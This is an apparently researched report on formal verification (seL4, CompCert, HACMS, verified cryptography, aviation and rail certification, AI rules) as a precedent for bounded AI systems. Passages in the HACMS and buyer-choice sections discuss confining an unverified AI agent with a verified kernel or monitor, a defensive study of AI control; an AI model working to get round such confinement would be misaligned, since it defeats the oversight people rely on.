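seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about 23 person-years to design, write and prove, or $362 for each line of code. The first version of CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three. Both perform nearly as well as comparable ordinary software, but their users are mostly in defence, vehicles, avionics and nuclear power. Linux, GCC and LLVM have kept almost everyone else. Verified cryptography and Amazon's verified access control have spread much further, because they replaced existing code without slowing it down.

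This software contains no AI, but it is a closer precedent for bounded systems than interpretable models are, because it comes with a machine-checked proof, which they lack. Its builders also kept unusually good records of what proofs cost before AI could write them.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can let an attacker take over the rest of the system. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible. It divides up memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and checks their permissions. Everything else, including disk and network drivers, runs outside the kernel as ordinary programs. When its developers finished the first proof in 2009, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C. Linux now has about 40 million lines of code.

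Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe four versions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last:

1. An abstract specification states what each operation must achieve.
2. An executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team generated it from a prototype that the designers could run and test.
3. The C code does the same job faster.
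4. The machine code is what the processor runs.

The proofs show that each version can do only what the previous one allows, so the kernel never crashes and always behaves as the abstract specification requires.

This chain greatly reduced the work needed for later proofs. The team proved that no program can change data without permission in the short abstract specification, and the result automatically applied to the C code. This took about seven person-months, a tenth of their estimate for proving it directly on the code. They also proved that, with the right configuration, one program cannot learn another's secrets.

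The proofs assume the hardware works correctly. They don't cover hand-written assembly code, start-up code or cache management, and they don't rule out leaks through the processor's caches.

Before the team began verifying the C code, students and other developers had found 16 defects in the kernel by using it. The team found another 144 during the proof. Many were simple typing errors, but they could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

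### What seL4 cost

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the C code meets the specification | 11 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Later proofs about security, machine code, system configuration and a faster way of passing messages added about 8.5 person-years.

The original project cost about $3.1m, or $362 a line. That is slightly less than ARIA now offers each of its cybersecurity teams, before allowing for inflation. The cost is usually compared with that of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for secure products. An industry rule of thumb is that software certified at the scheme's second-highest level costs $1,000 a line, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that conventional certification of the kernel would cost $8.7m.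 Even the scheme's highest level doesn't require a proof about the code, so for a buyer who needs high assurance anyway, the proof gave a stronger guarantee than certification and cost less.

The overhead of verifying a small kernel depends heavily on which unverified kernel it is compared with. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second verified kernel would take eight person-years, or $127 a line, because the tools now existed. They called this about twice the cost of ordinary software, since a standard formula predicts four person-years for a kernel of this size. But their own team wrote seL4, without the proof, in 2.2 person-years, which would make the verified version 3.6 times as much work. Pistachio, an earlier unverified microkernel, took about six person-years, and compared with that, verification adds only a third.

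### The cost of later changes

A verified program needs new proofs whenever its developers change it. Klein and colleagues recorded how long this took for several changes:

| Change | Time to design and write | Time to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed improvement | 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| New operation that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week |
| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
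| Permissions that expire after one reply | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change was small but took 17% of the original proof effort. The proof relies on *invariants*, facts that must remain true after every operation. Earlier versions of the kernel created and deleted permissions only under strict conditions, and many invariants depended on this. The change required the kernel to do both while passing a message. Some of the conditions did not hold at that point, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

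The effort a change requires therefore depends less on its length than on how many existing assumptions it affects. Verification suits software that rarely changes. Developers who add features every month would have to keep writing new proofs, although they would save the time that others spend fixing bugs. Klein and colleagues report that fixes to the verified code stopped.

### How fast seL4 runs

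Programs on a microkernel constantly request services from each other by passing messages, so the speed of message passing matters most. The verified version of seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message, about 10% more than the 206 cycles taken by OKL4 2.1, an unverified relative.

An early, unverified version of this part of seL4 took 224 cycles. The proof then revealed a few errors in rare cases, and the checks needed to fix them raised the time to 259. Further work brought it down to 227. The team's best unverified version takes 188, and they see no fundamental reason they couldn't verify it too. But the fastest code keeps changing as new processors appear, and each small gain would need another proof.

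Older verified kernels were far slower than seL4. In the 1970s, the simplifications that made it possible to verify UCLA Secure Unix slowed it roughly tenfold, and the more recent Verisoft project accepted a hundredfold slowdown. The slowdown that comes with verification can therefore shrink greatly as tools and designs improve.

### What CompCert proves

A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into machine code. A bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into faulty machine code without warning, so a proof about the original program may not hold for the code that runs.

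CompCert comes with a proof that its translation is faithful. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* states, roughly, that if the original program never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and CompCert compiles it without reporting an error, then the compiled program behaves only in ways the original allows. Behavior here means inputs, outputs and whether the program stops, but not how long it takes or how much memory it uses.

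A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem, just as a guard that kept aircraft circling forever would satisfy its safety theorem. A verified compiler's usefulness therefore needs separate testing.

One step in CompCert works much like ARIA's gatekeeper. Processors have only a few registers, the fastest places to store values, so the compiler has to decide which values can share one. Two values can't share a register if the compiled program needs both at the same time. An unproved program searches for a good arrangement, and a small proved program then checks it for conflicts. If it finds any, CompCert stops instead of producing faulty code.

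In 2009, the CompCert compiler and its proof comprised 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and had taken three person-years of work. Of those lines, 14% implemented the compilation itself and 76% were proof. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that the total had grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018.

CompCert took considerably less work to prove than seL4. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) suggests two reasons. A correct compiler is easy to specify, because the compiled program must behave like the original, whereas a kernel's specification is long. A compiler also works in separate stages, so its developers can prove each one independently, while the parts of a microkernel all depend on one another. Both reasons matter for bounded AI. An electricity grid's controller, for example, has a long specification and interacting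 parts, so it probably resembles the kernel more than the compiler.

### How fast CompCert's code runs

Programs compiled with CompCert run about twice as fast as those compiled with GCC, a widely used free compiler, when GCC's optimisations are turned off. In 2009 they were 7% slower than GCC's programs at its first level of optimisation and 12% slower at its second. The current CompCert manual still gives a gap of about 10% for the first level. The gap is larger for programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic because CompCert doesn't optimise loops.

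A verified compiler can optimise loops. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) describes a research version of CompCert that moves a calculation out of a loop if its result never changes. This greatly speeds up some programs, including ones for linear algebra. The manual for the official version still lists loop optimisations as missing, so a verified product can lack a feature for years after somebody has proved it correct.

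### Did the proof remove bugs?

Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to write random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers. If one compiled version gave a different answer from the others, its compiler was probably at fault.

Over about three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other leading free compiler. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisations turned off, a common precaution in safety-critical work.

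The wrong code from CompCert came from parts that the proof didn't cover. Six bugs were in an unproved early stage that interprets the C source. Two others occurred because the mathematical model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, and the assembler caught both. After CompCert's developers fixed these problems, six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no more wrong code. The tests also found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where the other compilers had most of theirs.

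The same tool found bugs in CompCert's unproved parts but not in its proved ones, which is strong evidence that the proof worked. The result also shows how an error in a world model can get past a valid proof.

But the unverified compilers improved as well. Over the versions the researchers compared, GCC and LLVM each became at least a thousand times less likely to crash on a random program, partly because developers fixed the bugs Csmith had found. For most programmers, the remaining compiler bugs are a minor problem compared with the bugs in their own code, so they have little reason to give up 10% of their programs' speed for a proof.

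### The HACMS experiment

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested whether verified parts could protect a whole vehicle from hackers. Its researchers worked on cars, helicopters and small drones. Each team had an open vehicle for trying out its methods and a restricted one for applying them. The aircraft team had a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

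A red team of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with access to the source code and documents. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. While the quadcopter was in the air, they made it reject its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The programme then ran in three phases of 18 months:

- In the first phase, the aircraft team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in new languages that rule out common memory errors. The result was about 80,000 lines of code. The team proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or comes from someone without the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The red team had another six weeks and couldn't break in.
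- In the second phase, the team put seL4 on the computer that handles communications and flight plans. They used it to separate the critical software from an ordinary copy of Linux, which ran a camera. This time, the red team started with full control of Linux. They destroyed the camera software during a flight, but they couldn't escape from Linux or disturb the quadcopter in any other way. The Little Bird also flew with the new software, 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.
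- In the third phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. Neither a dishonest mechanic nor a camera with malicious software already installed could make the helicopter leave that area.

Fisher and colleagues had an interest in the programme's success because they ran it, but the test was demanding, since the attackers knew the source code and started inside the vehicle's software. The red team wasn't allowed to attack the hardware or touch the aircraft, and a radio jammer could still have cut off the operator. The proofs covered only certain properties and parts of the software. After the first phase, the new quadcopter software had only about 80% of the original's ability to navigate between points on a map.

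The second phase is the most relevant to AI. The researchers protected the aircraft from a large, unverified program without proving anything about that program. A verified kernel could confine an AI agent in the same way. The monitor from the third phase is essentially the kind of shield researchers have tried with learned controllers.

### Who uses seL4

During the third phase of HACMS, researchers also studied how to use their methods in ground robots, ships' control systems, satellites and networked weapons. Defence has remained one of the main markets for seL4. According to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*, the founding members of the seL4 Foundation in 2020 were two Australian research institutions and four companies, including the defence supplier HENSOLDT Cyber and the engineering firm DornerWorks. Brecknell's *Next summit will be in Vancouver! Meet its co-chairs*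 names DornerWorks' seL4 technical lead as a co-chair of the foundation's 2026 summit.

Later members include Germany's cybersecurity agency (the Cyberagentur) and the US defence research organisation Riverside Research, which joined in January 2026. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi joined to develop software for drones and secure communicators.

seL4's most important supporter in vehicles is the Chinese electric-car maker NIO. Brecknell (2024), in *Welcome NIO, Silver sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2024*, reports that NIO has invested heavily in a full software platform for cars based on seL4. BlackBerry says that QNX, a commercial microkernel without a proof like seL4's, was in more than 250 million vehicles by 2024.

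Linux runs most servers, all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and, as part of Android, billions of phones. Microkernels can also reach billions of devices, as a predecessor of seL4 had by 2014, but that predecessor was unverified.

Research funding has also been fragile. In 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, shifted resources towards AI and stopped supporting the group that had created seL4. The group continued at the University of New South Wales.

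### Who uses CompCert

CompCert's best-documented user is MTU, a German company that makes diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power stations. If the grid fails, these engines help keep the reactor's cooling running. MTU used to compile the control software with a conventional compiler and its optimisations turned off, because it didn't trust them. With CompCert, it could turn optimisations on. Kästner and colleagues report that the processor's worst-case load fell by 28% and the memory needed for temporary data by about 40%. Switching required only one change to the C source, though MTU also had to write some assembly code and adapt its build process.

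For MTU, the verified compiler produced faster code than the unverified one it replaced, though GCC with full optimization would have produced faster code than either. A proof can therefore improve performance if the buyer would otherwise have to restrict the unverified product for safety.

Avionics took much longer. Airbus engineers were publishing experiments with CompCert in 2012. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced CompCert's approval for a computer on ATR's 42 and 72 turboprop airliners, where its use counts towards certification for the first time. According to the CompCert project's news page, the approval came 18 years after the compiler's first public release and took a "huge effort".

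Nearly all other C code still goes through conventional compilers. LLVM's compiler builds Apple's systems and Android, and GCC builds most versions of Linux.

### Verified code in browsers and the cloud

Verified software is usually, but not always, slower than the best alternative. Fisher and colleagues compared eight verified systems. An experimental web browser took 24% longer to load popular sites, and a hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, was up to twice as slow on most tests. But a verified cryptographic function was as fast as the one in the standard OpenSSL library, and a checker for untrusted browser code was faster than Google's. Fisher and colleagues argue that verified code tends to be slower because each optimization needs its own proof and most research teams stop once the speed is good enough, not because verified code is inherently slow.

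In cryptography, teams continued to adopt verified code. HACL*, a library from Inria, Microsoft Research and others, comes with proofs that its code computes the right answer, makes no memory errors and doesn't reveal secret keys through which steps it runs. In 2017 Mozilla added HACL*'s code for a common key-agreement method to Firefox and reported that it was about 20% faster than the old code on 64-bit computers. Python's developers have since adopted the library for the language's built-in hash functions.

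Fiat Cryptography, from MIT, generates verified arithmetic code for many encryption methods and types of processor. Programmers used to write this code by hand for each combination. Google adopted Fiat's code in the library that Chrome and Android use, because it matched the speed of hand-written C and saved work. Both projects have also supplied code to the Linux kernel, so verified code has reached far more people through small pieces of Linux than through seL4, the kernel meant as a safer foundation.

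Amazon's cloud business uses an authorisation engine to decide whether each request is allowed, about a billion times a second. Over four years, engineers wrote a new engine in Dafny, proved it correct and translated it into Java. Before switching to it in 2024, they compared its answers with the old engine's on 10¹⁵ real requests. The new engine was three times as fast, and customers noticed no other change. Amazon has also verified code for RSA, a common method for digital signatures. On the company's own processors, this code produces signatures 33% to 94% faster than before, depending on key length.

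In both of Amazon's cases, the proof helped make the code faster. Engineers are usually reluctant to optimise code that protects every customer's data, because a subtle mistake could be disastrous. They can make bolder changes once a computer can check that the faster version gives the same answers.

Amazon's engineers had started with a cheaper tool, which searches a system's design for rare errors but doesn't prove anything about the finished code. One of them promoted it to colleagues as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" to avoid putting them off by mentioning formal methods.

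### What the successful components have in common

| Component | What defines correct behaviour | Work needed to switch | Speed compared with the usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* and Fiat | Published standards | Replace a few functions | Equal or faster |
| Amazon's authorisation engine | The old engine's answers | None for customers | Three times as fast |
| CompCert | The C language standard | Recompile, with some adjustments | About 10% slower than lightly optimised GCC |
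| seL4 | Its own specification | Rebuild or adapt the whole system | Close to the fastest similar kernels |

The verified components that spread most widely do a small, stable job that developers could specify once. A mistake in them could expose millions of people's data. They were at least as fast as the code they replaced, and users didn't have to change anything. A few maintainers could therefore adopt them for everyone without having to persuade users that proofs are worth having.

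CompCert meets most of these conditions, but it is slower than its rivals, and few programmers would suffer serious harm from a compiler bug. seL4 is fast and protects against very damaging failures, but adopting it means finding or writing drivers, file systems and network software that Linux already has. Supporting new hardware also takes longer than it does for Linux, whose developers don't have to wait for a proof. In 2014 the proof covered only two generations of ARM processor, and the versions for Intel chips and multicore processors were unproved. The proofs have since been extended to 64-bit processors.

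The original seL4 proof cost about $3.1m, which many manufacturers could afford, so cost doesn't explain why so few of them chose seL4. Cost matters much more for the software people wanted, such as Linux. At seL4's rate of $362 a line, a proof of Linux would cost over $14bn, and probably much more, because every new feature must preserve invariants elsewhere in the kernel and Linux changes every day.

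A shortage of experts made this worse. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people in the world had expertise in formal methods. Delay also matters, since the first product to arrive wins in many markets. Fisher and colleagues expected full proofs to remain too expensive for fields such as online entertainment unless regulators, insurers or courts demanded them. Developers in those fields can still use weaker tools. Facebook, for example, adopted one that checks each change to its apps in under ten minutes, but only for a few kinds of error.

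By these standards, a bounded AI system has the best chance as a replacement for an existing controller with a narrow task, such as setting the output of power stations. A bounded general-purpose assistant would be closer to Linux, with too many uses to specify and too many changes to re-verify. Even the controller would lack a published standard that fully defines the right answer, which cryptography has.

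A buyer could instead confine an unverified general-purpose model with a small verified program, as HACMS did with Linux, but most of the money would still go to the company that makes the model.

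## How did aviation and rail rules create buyers for formal methods?

Aviation and rail rules created buyers for formal methods by barring manufacturers from selling an airliner or a driverless train without approved evidence that its software is safe. A proof can supply part of that evidence, but the rules rarely require one, and developers of most certified software still rely on tests and reviews. AI rules have created much weaker demand so far because they mostly call for test results and documents.

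In an unregulated market, a proof adds cost to software that the company could sell without it. Aircraft and train makers have to pay for a lot of assurance anyway, so a proof only has to cost less than the tests and reviews it replaces.

### The five levels of aviation software

The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued DO-178C, the current standard for software on civil aircraft, in 2011. Regulators in the US and Europe accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Engineers first assess how bad a failure of each piece of software could be, and this determines its level:

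| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

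Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. They note that, since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to aviation software that failed to implement its requirements.

Under DO-178B, the earlier version of the aviation software standard DO-178C, developers could add proofs to their tests but needed special agreement to use proofs instead. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which explicitly allows proofs to replace some tests.

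### One requirement, tested and proved

*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example from Airbus, a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The function must read a 32-bit status register exactly once. It returns "busy" if the busy bit is 1, "error" if the busy bit is 0 and the error bit is 1, and "OK" otherwise.

In the traditional process, an engineer works out test inputs and expected answers by hand and runs the tests on the aircraft's hardware. Colleagues review the requirement, the code and the tests. Three tests, one for each answer, exercise every branch of this function, but the register can hold about 4.3 billion values. Suppose the programmer mistakenly treated the unused bit beside the busy bit as another busy signal. If all three tests set the unused bit to 0, they would pass and still cover every branch. If the hardware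 then set that bit to 1, the function would wrongly report that the transfer was still running.

To prove the function correct, an engineer writes the requirement as a formal contract with three cases. A tool then tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every value of the register. The proof would fail if the code contained the programmer's mistake.

If developers use a proof instead of tests, they have no test coverage to measure. DO-333 requires them to show four other things:

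- Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption behind it is justified.
- The requirements specify the right output for every possible input.
- Data move through the code only as the design intends.
- The code does nothing that the requirements don't call for.

For the Airbus function, a tool can check that the three cases cover every input and don't overlap, but a person still has to look for unreachable code. The developers must also show that the proved property still holds in the compiled machine code, and they must test the complete software on its hardware. Developers who use SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs, can run these integration tests with and without the contracts compiled into the program. According to Military Embedded Systems, if the outputs match, the contracts probably haven't changed how the compiler translates the rest of the code.

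The proof saves the most work when the software changes, because the tool can repeat it automatically, whereas people have to update and review hand-written tests. Dassault Aviation tried static analysis, which establishes facts about a program without running it, on flight-control software for its business jets. Setting up the analysis took about one person-month. The manual check it replaced took just as long but had to be repeated for every release. Dassault therefore saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one.

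Each of Airbus's contracts describes a single function, so a change usually affects only a few proofs, and the tools can complete most of them automatically. With seL4, by contrast, updating the proof usually took longer than changing the code.

### What Airbus proves

Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus began moving formal tools from research into its software teams in 2001. That was ten years before DO-333, so the company had to agree its methods with the certification authorities. Proof has since replaced some testing of individual functions on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. In one case, it covered 30,000 lines of code.

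Airbus also uses static analysis to calculate upper limits on how long a program can run and how much temporary memory it can need. It counts these limits towards certification on many products.

By 2018, verification made up about 70% of Airbus's software development costs. The company wanted to cut the cost of detailed design and function-level verification by 75%. Its engineers now write detailed requirements in a formal language and choose between proof and testing for each function. Brahmi and colleagues estimated that proof could cover about 90% of the code. They also estimated that the tools could find about 90% of the proofs automatically once an engineer had described what stays true in each loop. They expected to save only 50% on the first two projects and had no definite measurements yet.

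A trustworthy compiler makes proofs about source code more valuable. According to AbsInt, the approval of the CompCert compiler for a computer on ATR's turboprop airliners means such proofs can replace some tests of the machine code, even when the compiler optimises that code. Brahmi and colleagues had named the same computer in 2018 as one of the next two projects for Airbus's new process.

### Rail standards recommend proof but require tests

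European rail suppliers long followed the EN 50128 standard. Its replacement, EN 50716, appeared in 2023, but countries could keep the old standard in force for some years. Slovakia is due to withdraw its version on 30 October 2026, according to ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024).

Both standards grade safety software by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. SIL 4 is for the most dangerous failures, such as those that could make trains collide. EN 50716 rates techniques at each level, as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) sets out:

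| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a component | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis of a component | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Running tests on a component | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| AI and machine learning in the software's design | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A supplier that omits a highly recommended technique normally has to justify the alternative, but the standard also lists combinations that an assessor must accept. At SIL 3 and 4, one combination is proof, testing and test coverage, and another replaces proof with static analysis. A supplier can therefore certify the most critical train software without a formal proof, but must test it even if it proves everything. Proof can save less work under this standard than under DO-333, which lets proof replace some tests.

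### Paris Métro line 14

The Paris transport operator RATP adopted formal methods before EN 50128 existed. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, traces this to the RER A commuter line, whose computerised train protection had more than 60,000 lines of code. Shortly before the software entered service in 1989, RATP became concerned about its safety and had it modelled mathematically. The model revealed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected in time.

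RATP then backed the B method for line 14, its first driverless line, which opened in 1998. The method works like this:

1. Engineers write an abstract model that states what must always be true, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track.
2. They add detail in stages until the model is close to a program.
3. At each stage, a tool lists *proof obligations*, the statements that must hold for the detailed version to respect the previous one. Software proves most of them, and people guide the rest.
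4. A translator turns the final version into ordinary code, in this case in the language Ada.

The line 14 model had over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada by one count and 150,000 by Bonvoisin's. The mailing-list post *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* reports 27,800 proof obligations. People had to help with 8.1% of them (about 2,250), which took 7.1 person-months at a rate of about 16 obligations per person per working day.

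The code proof for seL4 took 11 person-years and covered about a tenth as much code as the line 14 proofs. The line 14 figure leaves out the work of writing the models in a form that made most proofs easy, but the comparison still suggests that proofs take less work if engineers design the software for them from the start.

Engineers found no bugs in the proved software during validation, integration or on-site testing, or in the years of service that followed. This record comes from the operator and CLEARSY, which sells the B tools, and covers only the safety-critical software. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP official from 1998 who called the software "almost perfect the first time".

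Later projects reused the method and often the models. For an airport shuttle at Roissy that opened in 2007, CLEARSY produced safety software for Siemens that included 186,440 lines of Ada for the track-section controllers alone (CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*). Siemens and Alstom, which together held about 80% of the world metro market, both built product lines around B. Emergency braking on more than 30% of the world's automatic metros now relies on B, according to CLEARSY's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022). A supplier can spread the cost of a model over many sales because trains on every metro need to brake in much the same way.

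B was less successful for interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes. Bonvoisin reports that no supplier used B for interlocking and that the language was too far from signalling engineers' usual skills. RATP chose a more automatic kind of proof instead. Since 2010, it has also used its own proof tools to check suppliers' software, whatever methods the suppliers used.

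### How much did the rules cause?

Both RATP and Airbus used proof before the relevant standard recommended or explicitly allowed it. Engineers from companies that already used proof also helped write the aviation rules. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who described the DO-333 supplement while it was still being prepared, included staff from Airbus, NASA and an engine-control company. DO-333 mainly made it easier for other companies to use proof as Airbus had already negotiated to do.

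However, the general duty to show that software is safe was much older than these provisions, and it created the costs that Airbus wanted to reduce. RATP also needed strong evidence before it could run trains without drivers. French rules have required an independent safety assessor for urban rail since 2002, but RATP itself included formal methods in its calls for tender. RATP, as a knowledgeable customer that could refuse a product, may therefore have done more to get the B method adopted than the rail standard did.

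Most companies have not adopted formal methods. Brahmi and colleagues wrote that completely formal development was still not practical for most aviation software. In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, Lecomte (2020) reviewed 25 years of work with B and still called industrial uses of formal methods exceptions. Companies often cited "no explicit requirement from the market" as the reason.

The Common Criteria scheme shows that a strict standard doesn't create demand by itself. Its highest level requires formal models of a product's security policy and design, yet only a handful of products have reached it. Several are data diodes, simple devices that let data travel in only one direction. Most buyers never asked for the top level. The main international agreement requires countries to recognise each other's certificates only at the lower levels, so a vendor that paid for a higher one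 couldn't count on extra sales abroad. Smart cards are an exception, because banks and governments often insist on high levels. CLEARSY reports that the chips in tens of millions of cards have formally proven security policies.

### What certification costs, and what it misses

Certification slows the adoption of new methods. Nineteen years passed between DO-178B and DO-178C. Developers also need approval for tools whose results they rely on. At Airbus, a tool's approval once depended on the processor and operating system it ran on, so the company had to keep obsolete machines running, emulate them in software or make a costly move to new ones.

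These fixed costs favour established suppliers. EN 50716 lists 47 kinds of document for safety-related software and requires some checks to be independent of the developers. A company that sells hundreds of trains can absorb the cost of this work more easily than a start-up with one product. Even a small change to certified software needs an analysis of its effects, which would be a serious burden for an AI company that releases a new model every few months.

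Certification also failed to prevent the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A function called MCAS relied on a single sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation. US regulators had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

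The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would have succeeded. Moy and Ledinot had warned in 2013 that errors in aircraft in service tend to come from requirements, and that formal methods can't show that software requirements cover the safety needs of the whole system. A bounded AI system could fail the same way if experts approved a world model that assumed a reliable sensor and an alert pilot.

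### Would AI rules reward a proof?

The EU's AI Act is the broadest attempt to make assurance a condition of selling AI. It treats AI as high-risk in uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, and the safety of electricity and water supplies. Providers must manage risks, document the system, and make it appropriately accurate and robust. The duties were due to start in August 2026. The revised timetable, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, starts them in December 2027 for those uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

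A proof would count as evidence under the Act but would carry little extra weight. The Act requires tests against metrics chosen in advance and signed test reports, and a proof can't replace either. Providers of controllers for electricity or water can also assess their own compliance, so no outside assessor has to compare a proof with a test report. Technical standards for the Act could give proof more weight, as DO-333 did in aviation. CENELEC, which issued the rail standard, is one of the bodies writing these standards.

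Aviation is the field where a proof about AI is most likely to count toward certification. In 2023, the European regulator EASA and the supplier Collins Aerospace published a study of how formal methods could help verify machine learning. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI for systems that assist people or work alongside them. SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft. If the final rules let proofs about a network replace tests, buyers could benefit soon, because verifiers can already handle small, fixed networks such as those that give collision-avoidance advice. The rules would do little for bounded systems based on large language models, which nobody can verify.

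Rail rules are more restrictive, and EN 50716 doesn't recommend AI at any safety integrity level, even for a network with a proof. According to *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from Estonia's standards body, EVS, a draft amendment would mostly clarify the wording because standards for verifying AI in rail are still immature. The amendment would also explain that the table of discouraged techniques doesn't strictly apply to support tools. Suppliers could then more confidently use AI to help write ordinary software and its proofs, so rail might become a market for AI-written proofs before it accepts bounded AI.

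The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would put the most advanced AI systems through a federal testing programme before release. A developer with a proof would still have to take part, so the bill would reward good test results. The British government has not introduced a dedicated AI bill, so developers there have no general duty that a proof could satisfy.

Insurers could reward proof through lower premiums, but only if they trusted the world model. Suppose a failure would cost £10m and a proof limits its probability to 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected loss is then at most £10,000 a year. If the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong, and assumes failure would then be certain, the maximum expected loss rises to about £110,000 a year. The insurer would then gain more from evidence about the world model, including tests and operating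 records, than from a tighter proof. Some insurers have responded to uncertainty about generative AI by excluding it from ordinary liability policies. This gives its users a reason to look for better evidence, but no guidance on what kind to buy.

Liability law could create demand more directly. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules treat software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving negligence. In technically very complex cases, a court can presume that the product was defective, and the company must then rebut this. A formal proof could help the company do so if it covered the failure in question.

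The best-known US suits involve chatbots, including a 2025 case in which parents blamed ChatGPT for their son's suicide. A proof would rarely help in such cases, because nobody can formally specify harmful advice. But in a suit over an industrial controller, the injured person could argue that the maker should have used a safer design. A competitor's certified controller would be strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, provided it did the same job at a reasonable price.

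## When would a buyer choose the bounded system?

A buyer with a free choice should pick the bounded system when the expected losses it prevents exceed its cost plus the value of the usefulness given up. That is most likely where a single failure is very expensive, as on a power grid, or where attackers look for failures, as in network security. In most office work, failures do little damage and are easy to spot, so general-purpose models sell even though they fail often. A buyer with only a few dangerous tasks may do best with a general-purpose model whose riskiest actions must pass a small verified check.

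### The break-even test

Let p_u and p_b be the probabilities that the unconstrained and the bounded system fail at a task, and let L be the loss from one failure. S is the net value the buyer gives up on each task by choosing the bounded system, counting both worse results and a higher price. The bounded system is the better choice when

(p_u − p_b) × L > S

Suppose S is $40. If the unconstrained system fails on an extra 1% of tasks, the bounded system is worth choosing only when a failure costs more than $4,000. If the difference is 0.1%, a failure must cost more than $40,000.

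Better frontier models therefore shrink the market for guarantees. They fail less often, which reduces the left-hand side, and they do more useful work, which raises S. But buyers also give more important jobs to more reliable systems. A company that lets an AI draft payments today may let it send them next year, and a mistake would then lose the company the whole payment instead of taking someone a minute to correct.

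A failure rate measured on ordinary work is a poor estimate of p_u when the system faces attackers. Ordinary users might meet a flaw once in a million tasks, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can cause a failure every time.

The bounded system's probability of failure, p_b, can be higher than the certified limit because the world model may be wrong. If 1 task in 1,000 falls outside the world model and goes wrong, the bounded system is no more reliable than a frontier model that fails once in 1,000 tasks, even if its certified limit is 1 in 100,000.

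The cost of the world model and the proof is spread over all the tasks the system does. If they cost $4m, roughly what ARIA offers each of its cybersecurity teams, they add $4 to each of a million tasks or $400 to each of 10,000. With a risk difference of 0.1%, the bounded system would be worth buying only if a failure cost more than $4,000 in the first case or $400,000 in the second, even if it were otherwise just as good.

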